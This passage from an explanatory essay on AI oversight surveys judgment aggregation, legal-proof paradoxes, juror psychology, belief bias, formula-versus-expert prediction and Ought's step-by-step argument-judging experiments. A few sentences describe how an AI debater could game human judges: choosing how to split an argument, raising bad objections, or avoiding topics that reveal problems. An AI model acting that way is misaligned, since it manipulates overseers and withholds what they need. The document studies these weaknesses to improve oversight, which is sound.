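A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. It could let one member decide, which violates anonymity. It could accept only propositions that get more than a certain share of the vote, which leaves some questions open. With three propositions, requiring more than two thirds of the vote guarantees consistency, but in the contract case no proposition or negation would get that many votes, so the court would decide nothing. If deliberation brings people's views closer together, the combinations of votes that produce inconsistent verdicts may never arise, though nobody can guarantee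 that.

The most relevant escape for AI oversight is to give up systematicity. In a premise-based procedure, the group votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from the results. Factored evaluation does something similar when different people judge different steps and a rule combines their judgments into a verdict. In a conclusion-based procedure, each member answers the whole question, and the group adopts the majority answer. A jury that hears a debate and votes on the winner uses a conclusion-based procedure if each juror first judges the separate points.

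### Which vote is more often right?

In *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006), Bovens and Rabinowicz compare how often the two procedures reach the truth. A shorter version, *Democracy and Argument*, uses the example of a university department that should give tenure only to a candidate who is good at both teaching and research. In the example, every voter has the same chance of being right about each, and all errors are independent.

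If the department wants to be right about the candidate for the right reasons, the premise-based procedure is better. Whenever a majority judges both teaching and research correctly, a majority is right about each. The reverse doesn't hold, because the majority that is right about teaching and the majority that is right about research may consist of different people. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time on each question, the premise-based procedure is right for the right reasons 42% of the time, and the conclusion-based one 30%.

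If only the final answer matters, the conclusion-based procedure sometimes does better. For example, if a candidate teaches badly but does good research, a voter who misjudges both still votes no, which is correct. Errors of this kind help the conclusion-based procedure more. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that it tends to do better when the group is small, its members are not very accurate and few candidates deserve tenure. If each candidate has an even chance of being good at teaching and, independently, at research, their formulas give three voters who are each 60% accurate on each question a 73% chance of reaching the correct verdict under the conclusion-based procedure and 71% under the premise-based one. At 80% accuracy, the premise-based procedure does better, but only by about one percentage point.

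The difference can be very large in big groups. A voter who is right 60% of the time about teaching, and 60% of the time about research, will recognise a deserving candidate only 36% of the time. If a department of 101 such voters votes directly on tenure, a majority will almost never support a deserving candidate. If they vote on teaching and research separately, the candidate succeeds about 96% of the time. The problem is worse for longer arguments. A voter who is 90% accurate on each of ten premises will approve all ten premises of a sound argument only 35% of the time, so a large panel that votes on the conclusion will reject most sound arguments of that length.

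The voters in the model reach their verdicts on tenure by judging teaching and research separately and combining the results in their heads. The model doesn't include professors who judge holistically, by forming an overall impression of the candidate, so it can't show whether that impression would be more accurate.

*Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth* (Hartmann and Sprenger, 2011) argues that the earlier comparison was a little unfair. When Bovens and Rabinowicz compared how often each procedure gets every premise right, they counted it as an error whenever no single set of judgments won an absolute majority. Hartmann and Sprenger instead considered all rules that have no built-in preference for particular answers. They proved that the premise-based procedure is the best of these at getting every proposition right, if voters are right more often than not and their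 errors are independent. The gain over choosing the most common complete set of judgments is often small. The result also fails on questions where voters share a serious blind spot, because they are then no longer better than chance.

The result of the premise-based procedure can also depend on how finely the group divides the question, a problem Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open. Suppose a job requires French or German. One member of a panel thinks the applicant speaks only French, another thinks only German, and a third thinks neither. The applicant is rejected if the panel votes on each language separately, because each fails by two votes to one, but passes by two votes to one if the panel votes on "French or German". An AI system that chooses how to split its own argument could learn to choose whichever split gets its conclusion accepted, without saying anything false.

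### The conjunction paradox

Courts have long faced a version of the twenty-step problem. In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to prove each element of a claim "on the preponderance of the evidence", which many theorists read as a probability above 50%. Suppose a claim has two independent elements and the plaintiff proves each to a probability of 70%. Both pass, but the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the plaintiff wins on a claim that is more likely false than true. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this difficulty in 1977 as an objection to treating legal proof as a matter of probability, and it became known as the conjunction paradox.

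Schwartz and Sober, in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, consider the conjunction problem theoretical and of little consequence. They argue that the elements of most legal claims depend on each other, so accepting one makes the others more likely. Few real cases would therefore have every element above 50% but the whole claim below it. They also propose that juries first ask whether the whole claim is more than 50% likely, then check each element. A whole claim can't be more probable than any of its parts, so a jury that puts the claim at 60% and then one element at 40% has made a mistake somewhere. This seems a sensible use of local checks, since they can reveal a problem with the overall verdict without having to determine that verdict.

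Other replies change the measure of support. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1987 that the paradox disappears if courts look at likelihood ratios, because several independent testimonies together give more support than any one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rafal Urbaniak showed in 2019 that this doesn't always work, because the combined ratio can be lower than the ratios for the separate elements when the claim is itself a conjunction.

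*Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2014) replaces ordinary probability with a logic that allows degrees of truth, and argues that this resolves the paradox. One rule in such a logic, a graded version of the weakest-link rule, gives a conjunction the same value as its least certain part, so two elements at 70% make a claim at 70%. The rule would rate the twenty-step chain at 95%. That may be acceptable as a legal convention, but it is a poor guide to how often such chains contain a mistake.

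### Comparing whole explanations

Under Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo's relative plausibility theory, set out in *Clarifying relative plausibility*, judges and jurors compare the two sides' explanations of what happened instead of measuring each element against a threshold. The better explanation wins in a civil case, but the standard is higher in a criminal case. Pardo (2026) writes in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof* that a plausible defence explanation can create reasonable doubt even if the prosecution's is better. Explanations are better if they are coherent, fit the evidence and background knowledge, and have few gaps or unlikely assumptions. The winning explanation, if true, makes every element of the claim true, so there is no need to multiply the elements' probabilities.

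Many probabilists reply that they can do the same. Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof*, distinguishes rules that apply to each claim from rules that apply to a side's whole story, and rules with a fixed threshold from rules that compare the two sides. Only the rules that apply to each claim produce the paradox. A court could instead take each piece of evidence, divide its probability given the plaintiff's whole story by its probability given the defendant's, and multiply the resulting ratios. Di Bello claims only that this solves the paradox if Allen and Pardo's solution does. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, finds Allen and Pardo's theory an attractive description of how courts find facts but sees no conflict between it and probability.

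In *What is Relative Plausibility?*, Schwartz and Sober complain that Allen and Pardo's theory of relative plausibility is too vague to assess. If "more plausible" means "more probable", they see little new in the theory. If it means something else, Allen and Pardo need to explain whether, for instance, "*X* and *Y*" can be more plausible than *X* alone. Scholars also dispute how well the theory describes real jurors, who tend to build stories from the evidence. In *Thin empirics*, Simon (2019) is inclined to agree with Allen and Pardo's conclusion but objects that they offer no data or testable hypotheses.

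The disagreement matters most when both explanations may be wrong. Suppose the plaintiff's story is 40% likely and the defendant's is 20%. Allen and Pardo would let the plaintiff win because the plaintiff's story is twice as likely, but the plaintiff would lose under a 50% threshold. The remaining 40% belongs to stories that neither side has told, which Pardo points out American jurors may consider but don't have to. Ignoring those stories is a reasonable way to treat two litigants equally, but someone who supervises an AI system has less reason to ignore them, because the aim is to find the truth.

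The result also depends on how the opposing side states its case. In the example with two elements at 70%, the chance that both are true is 49%. There is a 21% chance that only the first is true, a 21% chance that only the second is, and a 9% chance that neither is. The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed comparing the plaintiff's claim with each of these alternatives separately, in which case the plaintiff wins easily. Urbaniak objected that the defendant could answer "not both", which is 51% likely. Similarly, in a debate between Alaska and Bali, the judge may rightly prefer Bali even though both are poor choices. If the question is whether to go to Bali at all, the other side can argue for any alternative.

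### Which rule suits which argument

Local checks work well for chains if the standard for each step rises with the number of steps. A simple way to set the standard is to divide the acceptable risk among the steps. In a chain of twenty, the risk of any false step stays below 5% if each step has less than a 0.25% chance of being false. This works however the errors are correlated, because the chance that at least one step is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Judges can perhaps meet the 0.25% standard when they check subtractions, but they are unlikely to meet it when they decide whether an experiment is relevant.

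When several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, judges should report how strong each piece is, as a likelihood ratio, rather than whether it passes. Once someone has set the starting odds and worked out how far the pieces overlap, the right rule is to multiply the ratios. A weakest-link rule, such as the one Ought used, is a poor fit here because a single weak piece would be enough to reject a strong case.

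A judge comparing rival explanations should assess each one as a whole, with checks on individual parts as a secondary safeguard. A failed check should lower the judge's confidence in an explanation but not automatically rule it out, since the rival may have worse faults. The judge should also be able to answer "neither".

Many real arguments combine these shapes, and the person who combines the verdicts has to know how the parts fit together. Otherwise the result can be badly wrong even if every judge has assessed the evidence correctly. Suppose a conclusion requires three independent claims, and each claim starts at even odds and has three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each claim then reaches 8 to 1, or 89%, and the chance that all three are true is about 70%. If every piece of evidence had to meet a 90% pass mark, the argument would be wrongly rejected.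 Multiplying all nine ratios as if they supported a single claim would wrongly give odds of 512 to 1 in the argument's favour.

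## How people weigh evidence and arguments, according to psychology

Every aggregation rule requires separate verdicts on the parts. Psychologists who study how people decide complicated cases, mostly with mock jurors, find that people seldom form such verdicts unless asked. Yet research on prediction and hiring suggests that people would often decide better if they judged the parts separately.

### Jurors and their stories

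The best-known account of how jurors decide is Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, which began with an interview study, *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986). Pennington and Hastie showed people from jury pools a film of a murder trial in which the defendant pleaded self-defence, then asked them to explain their verdicts. People told stories in which one event led to another and the characters' motives explained their actions, rather than listing points for and against.

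According to Pennington and Hastie's chapter in *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), people who chose different verdicts had built different stories of what happened from the same testimony. They didn't differ systematically in how they understood or applied the legal definitions.

In *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996), Hastie and Pennington set out what makes a juror accept a story. It has to explain nearly all the evidence. It also has to be coherent, meaning that it doesn't contradict itself or the accepted facts, fits what the juror knows of the world, and isn't missing parts such as a motive. Jurors are more confident if they can find only one coherent story. Judging each witness separately can't show whether a story has these properties. Allen and Pardo's relative plausibility theory includes a similar list in its account of legal proof.

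There can be good reasons to judge evidence in this way. In the Simpson trial, the prosecution relied mainly on DNA from bloodstains, and one of the defence's stories was that a racist detective had planted some of the blood. If he had, a perfect match would not be evidence of who committed the murders. A juror therefore couldn't weigh the match without deciding whether to trust the detective. Hastie and Pennington suggest that Black Americans found the planting story more plausible than white Americans did because far more of them had experienced or heard about police misconduct.

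An interview can't show that a story produced a verdict, since the juror may have made up the story when the interviewer asked. Pennington and Hastie's *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987) describes a second study that partly answers this objection. After reaching a verdict, mock jurors read sentences and said which ones had appeared in the evidence. They were more likely to "recognise" sentences that belonged to the story behind their own verdict, even if those sentences had not appeared in the evidence. People therefore seem to build stories without being asked, though they might still decide first and construct the story afterwards. In a third experiment, reordering the testimony changed the verdicts, which suggests that stories help to cause verdicts.

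Jurors also tend to skip separate questions that the law requires them to answer. In *What's the story?* (2008), Hastie describes twenty students who thought aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages. The judge's instructions listed four conditions for recklessness, all of which had to hold, so the law prescribed a weakest-link rule. Fifteen students relied mainly on a narrative, three worked through the legal elements, and two fitted no category. Only six said they had considered whether the company's conduct fell far short of ordinary care, which was one of the four conditions, and only one fully considered every element in the instructions. That last figure overstates the problem a little, because a student who finds one condition unmet doesn't need to consider the others.

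Hastie and Pennington argue in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that a consistent, plausible story leads jurors to give too little weight to the credibility of its sources and the strength of the inferences connecting evidence to conclusion. Those are the things a local check is supposed to examine. They also watched four trial judges respond to two of the cases they had used with jurors. The judges built stories too, but spent much more time on credibility and inference. Four judges are too few to establish anything, but the result is at least encouraging for anyone who hopes to train people to do local checks. Hastie and Pennington acknowledge that the research mostly used ordinary criminal cases, not ones that arouse strong prejudice or emotion, and that a few mock jurors didn't follow the pattern.

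When jurors compare whole stories, a weak defence can hurt the defendant more than no defence. If they added up the evidence instead, a weak defence would help slightly or make no difference. In *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (1999), Hastie reports that mock jurors convicted 48% to 54% of the time when the defence told a weak story and 42% to 45% when it told none. The difference was not statistically reliable, but Hastie's later review cites a 2002 study by McKenzie, Lee and Chen that found the same pattern. A weak defence story may make the prosecution's story look better. Jurors could also reasonably infer that a defendant with a better story would have told it, much as the judge in a debate assumes that Alice would have used a better reply if she had one.

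Jurors still respond to the evidence. In *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided the cases their juries heard, and judge and jury agreed in roughly 78% of criminal cases. Agreement doesn't prove that either was right, particularly if judges also think in stories.

### Ratings that shift to fit the verdict

When jurors build a story, their ratings of individual pieces of evidence also change, which causes trouble for a rule that aggregates those ratings. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave college students a case about a company that sued an investor over a message on an internet bulletin board. The students had to consider whether the message was true, whether it had caused the company's collapse, and whether a bulletin board was more like a newspaper or a telephone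 network. They rated arguments on such points in isolation before seeing the case, and again after reaching a verdict.

At first, a student's view on one point did little to predict their views on the others. By the end, the students' ratings had shifted to match their verdicts, and they tended to find the side they had chosen, whether the investor or the company, stronger on nearly every point. Their memories of their original ratings shifted in the same direction, so they couldn't easily have noticed the change. They were also very confident, although the case was difficult and ambiguous. In one experiment, Holyoak and Simon gave some students extra information about a single issue. This shifted their verdicts and also their ratings on issues that had little or nothing to do with the information.

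Holyoak and Simon explain these coherence shifts with a model called constraint satisfaction. It represents each claim, including the possible verdicts, as a node in a network. Claims that fit together strengthen each other, and rival claims weaken each other. These effects pass back and forth along the links until the strengths of the claims stop changing. An argument for the investor therefore strengthens the verdict for the investor, which strengthens every other argument on that side.

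In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, Simon, Snow and Read (2004) found similar shifts when participants judged a criminal case. The pattern held when they varied the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof, and it appeared in people with different attitudes. When participants changed their minds about the verdict, their ratings of the facts changed to match, which is hard to explain if the ratings simply reflect a fixed opinion about each fact.

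Some shifting is legitimate. If DNA places a man at the scene, a juror should be more inclined to believe a witness who says she saw him there, because she is more likely to be right. But the likelihood ratio of her testimony need not change. And whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper has no bearing on whether a message posted there was true.

Small shifts matter because an aggregation rule compounds them. Suppose there are ten independent pieces of evidence. Five have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of guilt, and five have a ratio of ½, which counts equally against it. They cancel out, so if the odds began even, they stay even. Now suppose a judge who leans towards guilt rates every piece just 25% too favourably to the prosecution. The ratios become 2.5 and 0.625, and the final odds are

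2.5<sup>5</sup> × 0.625<sup>5</sup> = 1.25<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.3 to 1,

which is a 90% probability of guilt. A colleague who leans equally far the other way would arrive at about 10%. The rule treats the ten ratings as ten separate pieces of information, but the errors all come from one leaning. Here a strict mechanical rule turns a faint impression into near certainty.

Formal scoring doesn't necessarily prevent this. In another chapter of Klein and colleagues' book, Montgomery cites a finding that boxing judges tend to pick the winner long before the match ends, and takes this to suggest that they then discount what the other boxer does. A debate judge who has chosen a side after the opening statements may likewise discount the other side's points when checking the decisive step.

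Simon's *A Third View of the Black Box* (2004) reports that asking people to seriously consider whether the other side had the better case reduced coherence shifts but did not eliminate them. A more thorough remedy is to collect the ratings before the judge has a verdict to defend.

### Judging an argument apart from its conclusion

Judging an argument in isolation won't remove the opinions people bring to it. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 Americans how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal. Each person then read one 75-word argument for or against each claim and rated its quality on a six-point scale. Good arguments gave relevant evidence, arguments from authority mainly reported that a well-known person or organisation agreed, and inconsistent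 arguments placed evidence against their own conclusion between two pieces of evidence for it.

On average, people rated good arguments 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones 0.66 points higher than arguments from authority, a total difference of 1.45 points. But someone at one end of the belief scale rated the same argument about 1.95 points higher than someone at the other end.

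This comparison is between the people with the most extreme beliefs. The effect was about a third of a point for each step on the seven-point belief scale, so the ratings of two people who differ by two steps would differ by roughly 0.65 points. That is less than the gap between a good argument and an inconsistent one. The effect was also about the same for all three types of argument, so belief shifted a person's ratings without making good and bad arguments harder to tell apart. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), Deans-Browne and Singmann used a different kind of analysis and report that people with stronger beliefs were even better at telling good arguments from bad ones. They say this raises questions about how best to measure the bias.

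*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three further experiments that Deans-Browne and Singmann published in *Cognition*. In the first, belief had roughly three times as large an effect as argument quality. In the second, half the participants rated the arguments before being asked about their beliefs, to test whether asking about beliefs first had prompted people to use them. The results were the same.

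The third experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the conclusion. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants preferred the version that matched their own political leaning. They also thought better of the inconsistent arguments than of the appeals to authority, although Deans-Browne remarked that the inconsistent ones made little sense on a careful reading. Readers have to compare sentences with one another to spot that fault, so reading a whole argument doesn't guarantee that people will notice how its parts relate.

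Telling people to concentrate on the evidence doesn't remove the effect either. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (2025), Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues instructed 112 people to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Ratings still differed by 1.2 points between the ends of the belief scale, compared with 0.68 points between good and inconsistent arguments. The researchers suspected that an argument people agree with reminds them of related facts, which then seem to be part of its support. The results of a surprise memory test didn't consistently support this explanation.

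Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues point out that using prior beliefs isn't necessarily irrational. They cite a model by Hahn and Oaksford in which a reasonable person's view of an argument depends partly on what they already believe. A surprising conclusion calls for better evidence, and an argument for something very improbable is more likely to contain a mistake. But this defence works best for a person making up their own mind. If ten judges each rate one subclaim, and all rate it a little higher because they agree with the main conclusion, the aggregation rule counts their shared belief ten times, as it does with the juror's leaning. Hiding the main conclusion from them would help, except where a subclaim is itself something they already believe or reject.

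### When an objection has been answered

Debate also relies on judges to disregard an objection once someone has refuted it. In the formal theory of argumentation that computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed in 1995, an argument defeated by an objection becomes acceptable again if another argument defeats the objection. Computer scientists call this reinstatement. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people reason this way.

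One of their examples concerns Mary's phone bill. Argument A is that Mary doesn't limit her phone use, so her bill is large. Argument B is that she has a speech disorder, so she does limit her phone use. Argument C is that she is a singer, so she has no speech disorder. B defeats A, but C defeats B, so according to the theory A should be acceptable again.

In the first experiment, twenty people in Dubai each solved 18 problems with this structure. They saw A alone, A with B, or all three arguments, and rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average rating was 5.9 for A alone, 4.0 for A with B, and 5.2 for all three. Refuting the objection therefore recovered only 1.2 of the 1.9 points lost. A second experiment with 47 people also found an incomplete recovery.

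Rahwan and colleagues suggest that one objection, even a refuted one, prompts people to think of others. Another possible explanation is that people thought B might still be right, which would give them good reason not to restore their full confidence in A. In the researchers' separate check with 18 people, C lowered confidence in B's conclusion only from 5.1 to 4.1, about the middle of the scale. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but in either case people treated defeat as a matter of degree, whereas in the theory an argument is either defeated or not.

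The second experiment also included a harder case, in which two arguments defeat an objection but contradict each other. For example, the original argument is that Cody can't escape by flying, and the objection is that Cody is a bird and so can fly. One reply is that Cody is a rabbit, and another is that Cody is a cat. The replies can't both be true, but either would defeat the objection. Formal theories disagree about whether the original argument should then recover. Among the participants, it recovered about as well as it did after a single reply, whether or not they preferred one reply to the other. People can evidently follow an argument's structure quite well, even when it isn't simple.

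The remaining loss of confidence is a problem for debate, because a dishonest debater could lower a judge's confidence in a true claim by raising bad objections, even if the honest debater answers them all. Rahwan and colleagues advise that an artificial agent arguing with people may do better to avoid topics that reveal an objection, even if it has an answer ready. A debater that learned to do this would have a reason not to mention problems the judge should hear about.

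### Formulas against overall impressions

The evidence so far suggests that splitting up a case works against the way people think, but much older research suggests that this is a reason to do it. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways to predict outcomes such as whether a student would succeed or a prisoner would reoffend. An expert could form an overall judgment from the information, or someone could put the information into a fixed formula. Meehl found about twenty studies, and the experts did better in almost none of them.

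Later reviews came to similar conclusions. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Many studies showed little difference. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, where one would expect an overall impression to be especially strong.

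The difference is larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared how well overall judgments and formulas predicted job performance. Overall judgments had a correlation of 0.28 with later performance and formulas had one of 0.44, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect. Experts were less accurate than the formulas even when they knew the job and the organisation well.

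The formulas needn't be sophisticated. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that putting the scores on a common scale and adding them with equal weights often works well. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings faculty later gave them. Adding up the students' test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of their previous colleges gave a correlation of 0.48.

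One reason people predict less accurately than a formula that adds up scores is that they're inconsistent, and may weigh the same grades differently on Monday and on Thursday. A formula repeats its mistakes, but it weighs the same grades the same way every time. People also give weight to vivid details that predict little.

This evidence supports only part of what factored evaluation does. Most of the studies compare ways to combine information, often test scores that no judge had to produce. They support taking the final step, combining the information, away from the judge, but they provide much less evidence about whether people can rate the parts of an argument accurately.

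### Rating the parts first

When people rate several qualities of the same person, their general impression of that person tends to influence every rating. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and it is closely related to the coherence shift. Edward Thorndike described it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique, leadership and character matched each other far too closely.

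As a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Daniel Kahneman designed an interview to limit this effect. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he recounts that interviewers had to ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before moving on to the next. They disliked being treated like machines, so Kahneman let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had, though far from perfectly, and the closing intuitive score did just as well as the sum. Holistic judgment was evidently useful when the interviewer had first scored each trait separately.

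Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony turned this into a procedure for large business decisions, the mediating assessments protocol, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Before looking at the options, the decision-makers list a handful of assessments that the decision should depend on. For a company considering buying another, these might include the target's finances and the quality of its managers. People then rate each item on its own evidence, as independently of the other items as possible and preferably by comparison with similar cases. Unless one of the ratings rules the option out, the decision-makers wait until all of them are complete before they look at them together, discuss a verdict and allow themselves to use intuition.

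The protocol therefore keeps an overall impression from influencing the ratings of the parts, without requiring anyone to combine those ratings by formula. Most of the support for it comes from research on interviews, where the evidence is good. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews differ in several ways, including asking every candidate the same questions, so this gap doesn't measure the benefit of independent ratings alone. It is also much harder to establish whether an acquisition was wise than whether a soldier did well.

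The advance list could also help oversight by revealing omissions. If Ms Hale's prospective employer had written "accuracy of accounts" on a list before opening the reference letter, the employer would have found nothing in the letter to enter beside it. Checking each sentence of the letter missed that gap. The list works because the employer, rather than the letter's writer, chose the parts.

### When splitting makes an estimate worse

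Studies of quantity estimation give the clearest evidence that splitting a problem can also do harm. For example, one might estimate how many litres of paint a city uses each year by multiplying the number of buildings, the share painted each year and the litres per building. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked when this is better than guessing the total directly. They first reanalysed two published studies and found that splitting helped on nine problems where the answer was an extreme number and people were very unsure of it, but not on the other six. In their own experiments, with 280 people and ten problems, splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities but often made estimates of other quantities less accurate.

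Simple arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose an estimate is the product of four numbers, and people are typically wrong by a factor of 2 on each. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 4. If the errors are all in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 16. Splitting the estimate is worthwhile for someone whose direct guess would be wrong by a factor of 100, but not for someone who would be within a factor of 3. Bowkis and colleagues ask whether each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. This test is slightly too weak, because the pieces have to be easier by enough to make up for the errors that combining them adds.

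### How both findings can be true

The research on juries and the research on formulas can both be right because they mostly concern different steps. Holyoak and Simon's students changed their ratings of the parts after seeing the whole, while Meehl's experts had the parts but combined them badly. Dawes similarly argued that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at integrating it. People may therefore be able to rate parts reasonably well when something keeps the whole from influencing their ratings, even though they combine the parts poorly.

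Pennington and Hastie found some direct support for this in *Explaining the Evidence* (1992). When mock jurors gave a single judgment at the end of a case, the story model described them better than models in which people update a running total. When they gave a judgment after each block of evidence, the running-total models described them well. Changing when people have to answer can apparently weaken their habit of judging evidence as a whole. But these jurors were still judging the whole case each time, with all the earlier evidence in mind, so they weren't performing local checks.

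Shaw (1996), in *The Cognitive Processes in Informal Reasoning*, similarly found that when people objected to an argument, they tended to dispute whether its premises were true and seldom asked whether the premises supported the conclusion. They did better when they had to rate the two separately. People's apparent inability to judge parts may come largely from not being asked about them.

This favours having a judge, or preferably several, rate the parts before learning which verdict the ratings will support. A fixed rule should then combine the ratings, or a person should form an overall view only at the end. Scoring each point after reading an entire debate does little to keep the judge's overall impression from influencing the scores. Ought's method of showing each participant a single step comes much closer to the recommended order.

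### When an opponent chooses the parts

In these studies of prediction, nobody was choosing the evidence to defeat the formula. Job applicants try to impress, but they can't decide which tests the employer will use. A debater, however, writes the argument and often decides how to divide it. If the debater knows that the judge will add up ten ratings, the obvious strategy is to supply ten points that rate well, whether or not they matter. Formulas could become less accurate when people choose evidence this way, even if they remain better than people's impressions in ordinary hiring.

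Dawes's formulas also depend on knowing whether a higher value of each score is a good or bad sign. Better grades are a good sign almost regardless of the rest of the application. What one part of an argument implies often depends more on the other parts. In the Simpson trial, the bloodstains were evidence of guilt unless somebody had planted them. A rule that added up separate ratings for the blood and for the detective's honesty would not capture this dependence.

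Formulas also work partly because people can use feedback to improve them. An employer can compare its ratings with how people perform years later and correct the formula's weights. People who supervise AI systems could calibrate a rule only on questions with known answers, then hope that it also works on harder ones.

Finally, Meehl described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a man is very likely to go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has broken his leg. The prediction is now plainly wrong, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs. In practice, experts who may overrule a formula tend to see far too many such exceptions, which is why Meehl wanted exceptions to be rare. But an opponent can deliberately look for cases that the formula doesn't cover. The outside accountant who redid Ms Hale's books is one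 of these exceptions, and her former employer deliberately didn't mention him.

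## Experiments that split one argument among several human judges

In 2019 Ought began testing whether people could judge a text they hadn't read by checking small pieces of what others said about it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an early version, in which a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly, and the other tried to make the judge accept a wrong answer. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, but a new judge then had to decide, in the same way, which expert had answered each question honestly. Nobody could misquote the review, so quotations were the only evidence judges could rely on.

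The trees of questions soon became too large to manage. One grew to 42 questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and after more than two months it had no final answer. Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways of questioning the experts as they tried to win, but they mostly didn't, and Ought acknowledged that it hadn't shown the method to be reliable. To keep the trees small, Ought had the two experts agree to explore a single branch, which made the game much more like debate.

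### Claims about film reviews

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), judges no longer had to think of questions because an expert wrote out the whole argument in advance. The expert read a randomly chosen review by the critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. They then built the best case for the claim, whether or not it was true. A second expert attacked each step, using only quotations from the review.

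Each argument came in three versions. Some judges saw the claim alone, and others saw it with quotations for and against it. The two-level version added subclaims, and each judge saw one step of the argument.

At least four people judged each step and they often disagreed, so Ought decided whether the step passed by comparing a chosen percentile of their probabilities with a threshold. If four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails at any threshold above that. With a low percentile, the most sceptical judges largely decide the result. Ought then applied its weakest-link rule to the steps.

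Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments. More than half of the judgments were about the 207 steps of the two-level versions. In the results below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were correct.

| What judges saw | Setting | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
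|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | best fit | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Claim with quotations | best fit | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| One step of a two-level argument | best fit | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| One step of a two-level argument | median judgment, threshold of 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Judges who saw only the claim gave a median answer of 50%, and when Ought made people choose between true and false, they got 20 of 51 claims right. The two-level result looks encouraging by comparison, since 10 of the 11 claims that passed were true.

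However, Ought chose the best-fit settings after seeing the data, picking whichever setting accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. The same procedure produced an accuracy of 0.55 from judges who knew nothing, when rejecting every claim would have scored about 0.51, so fitting probably inflated the other figures too. With only 49 arguments, the 0.69 figure also has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, not counting the effect of fitting. Under other settings, the accuracy of the two-level version fell as low as 0.55.

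The setting that worked best used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. Since seven or eight people judged a typical step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest answer anyone gave. An argument received about 32 judgments in all, and one very sceptical judge could cause it to be rejected. This worked because the judges were too trusting. For most steps their average answer was above 50%, even when the expert had written a false claim. Some true claims convinced nearly everyone, but the judges never doubted a false claim with that much agreement.

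The experiment also provides less evidence about splitting than its design suggests. Judges who saw a claim with its quotations had a complete, if short, argument, and Ought couldn't tell whether the two-level version did any better than that. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some judges in the two-level version saw more text. No group read an entire two-level argument before giving a verdict. The gain over the bare claim shows that people can make some use of evidence, but not that they use it better in pieces.

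Ought reported other weaknesses. Its staff wrote the claims knowing the experiment's purpose, and chose claims that suited a two-level argument. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and discarded answers from people who said they had seen too much.

### What the judges missed

To study the mistakes, Ought used a different setting from the best-fit one, under which a step passed if the 25th percentile was above 50%. The method then accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. The best-fit setting accepted only one false claim.

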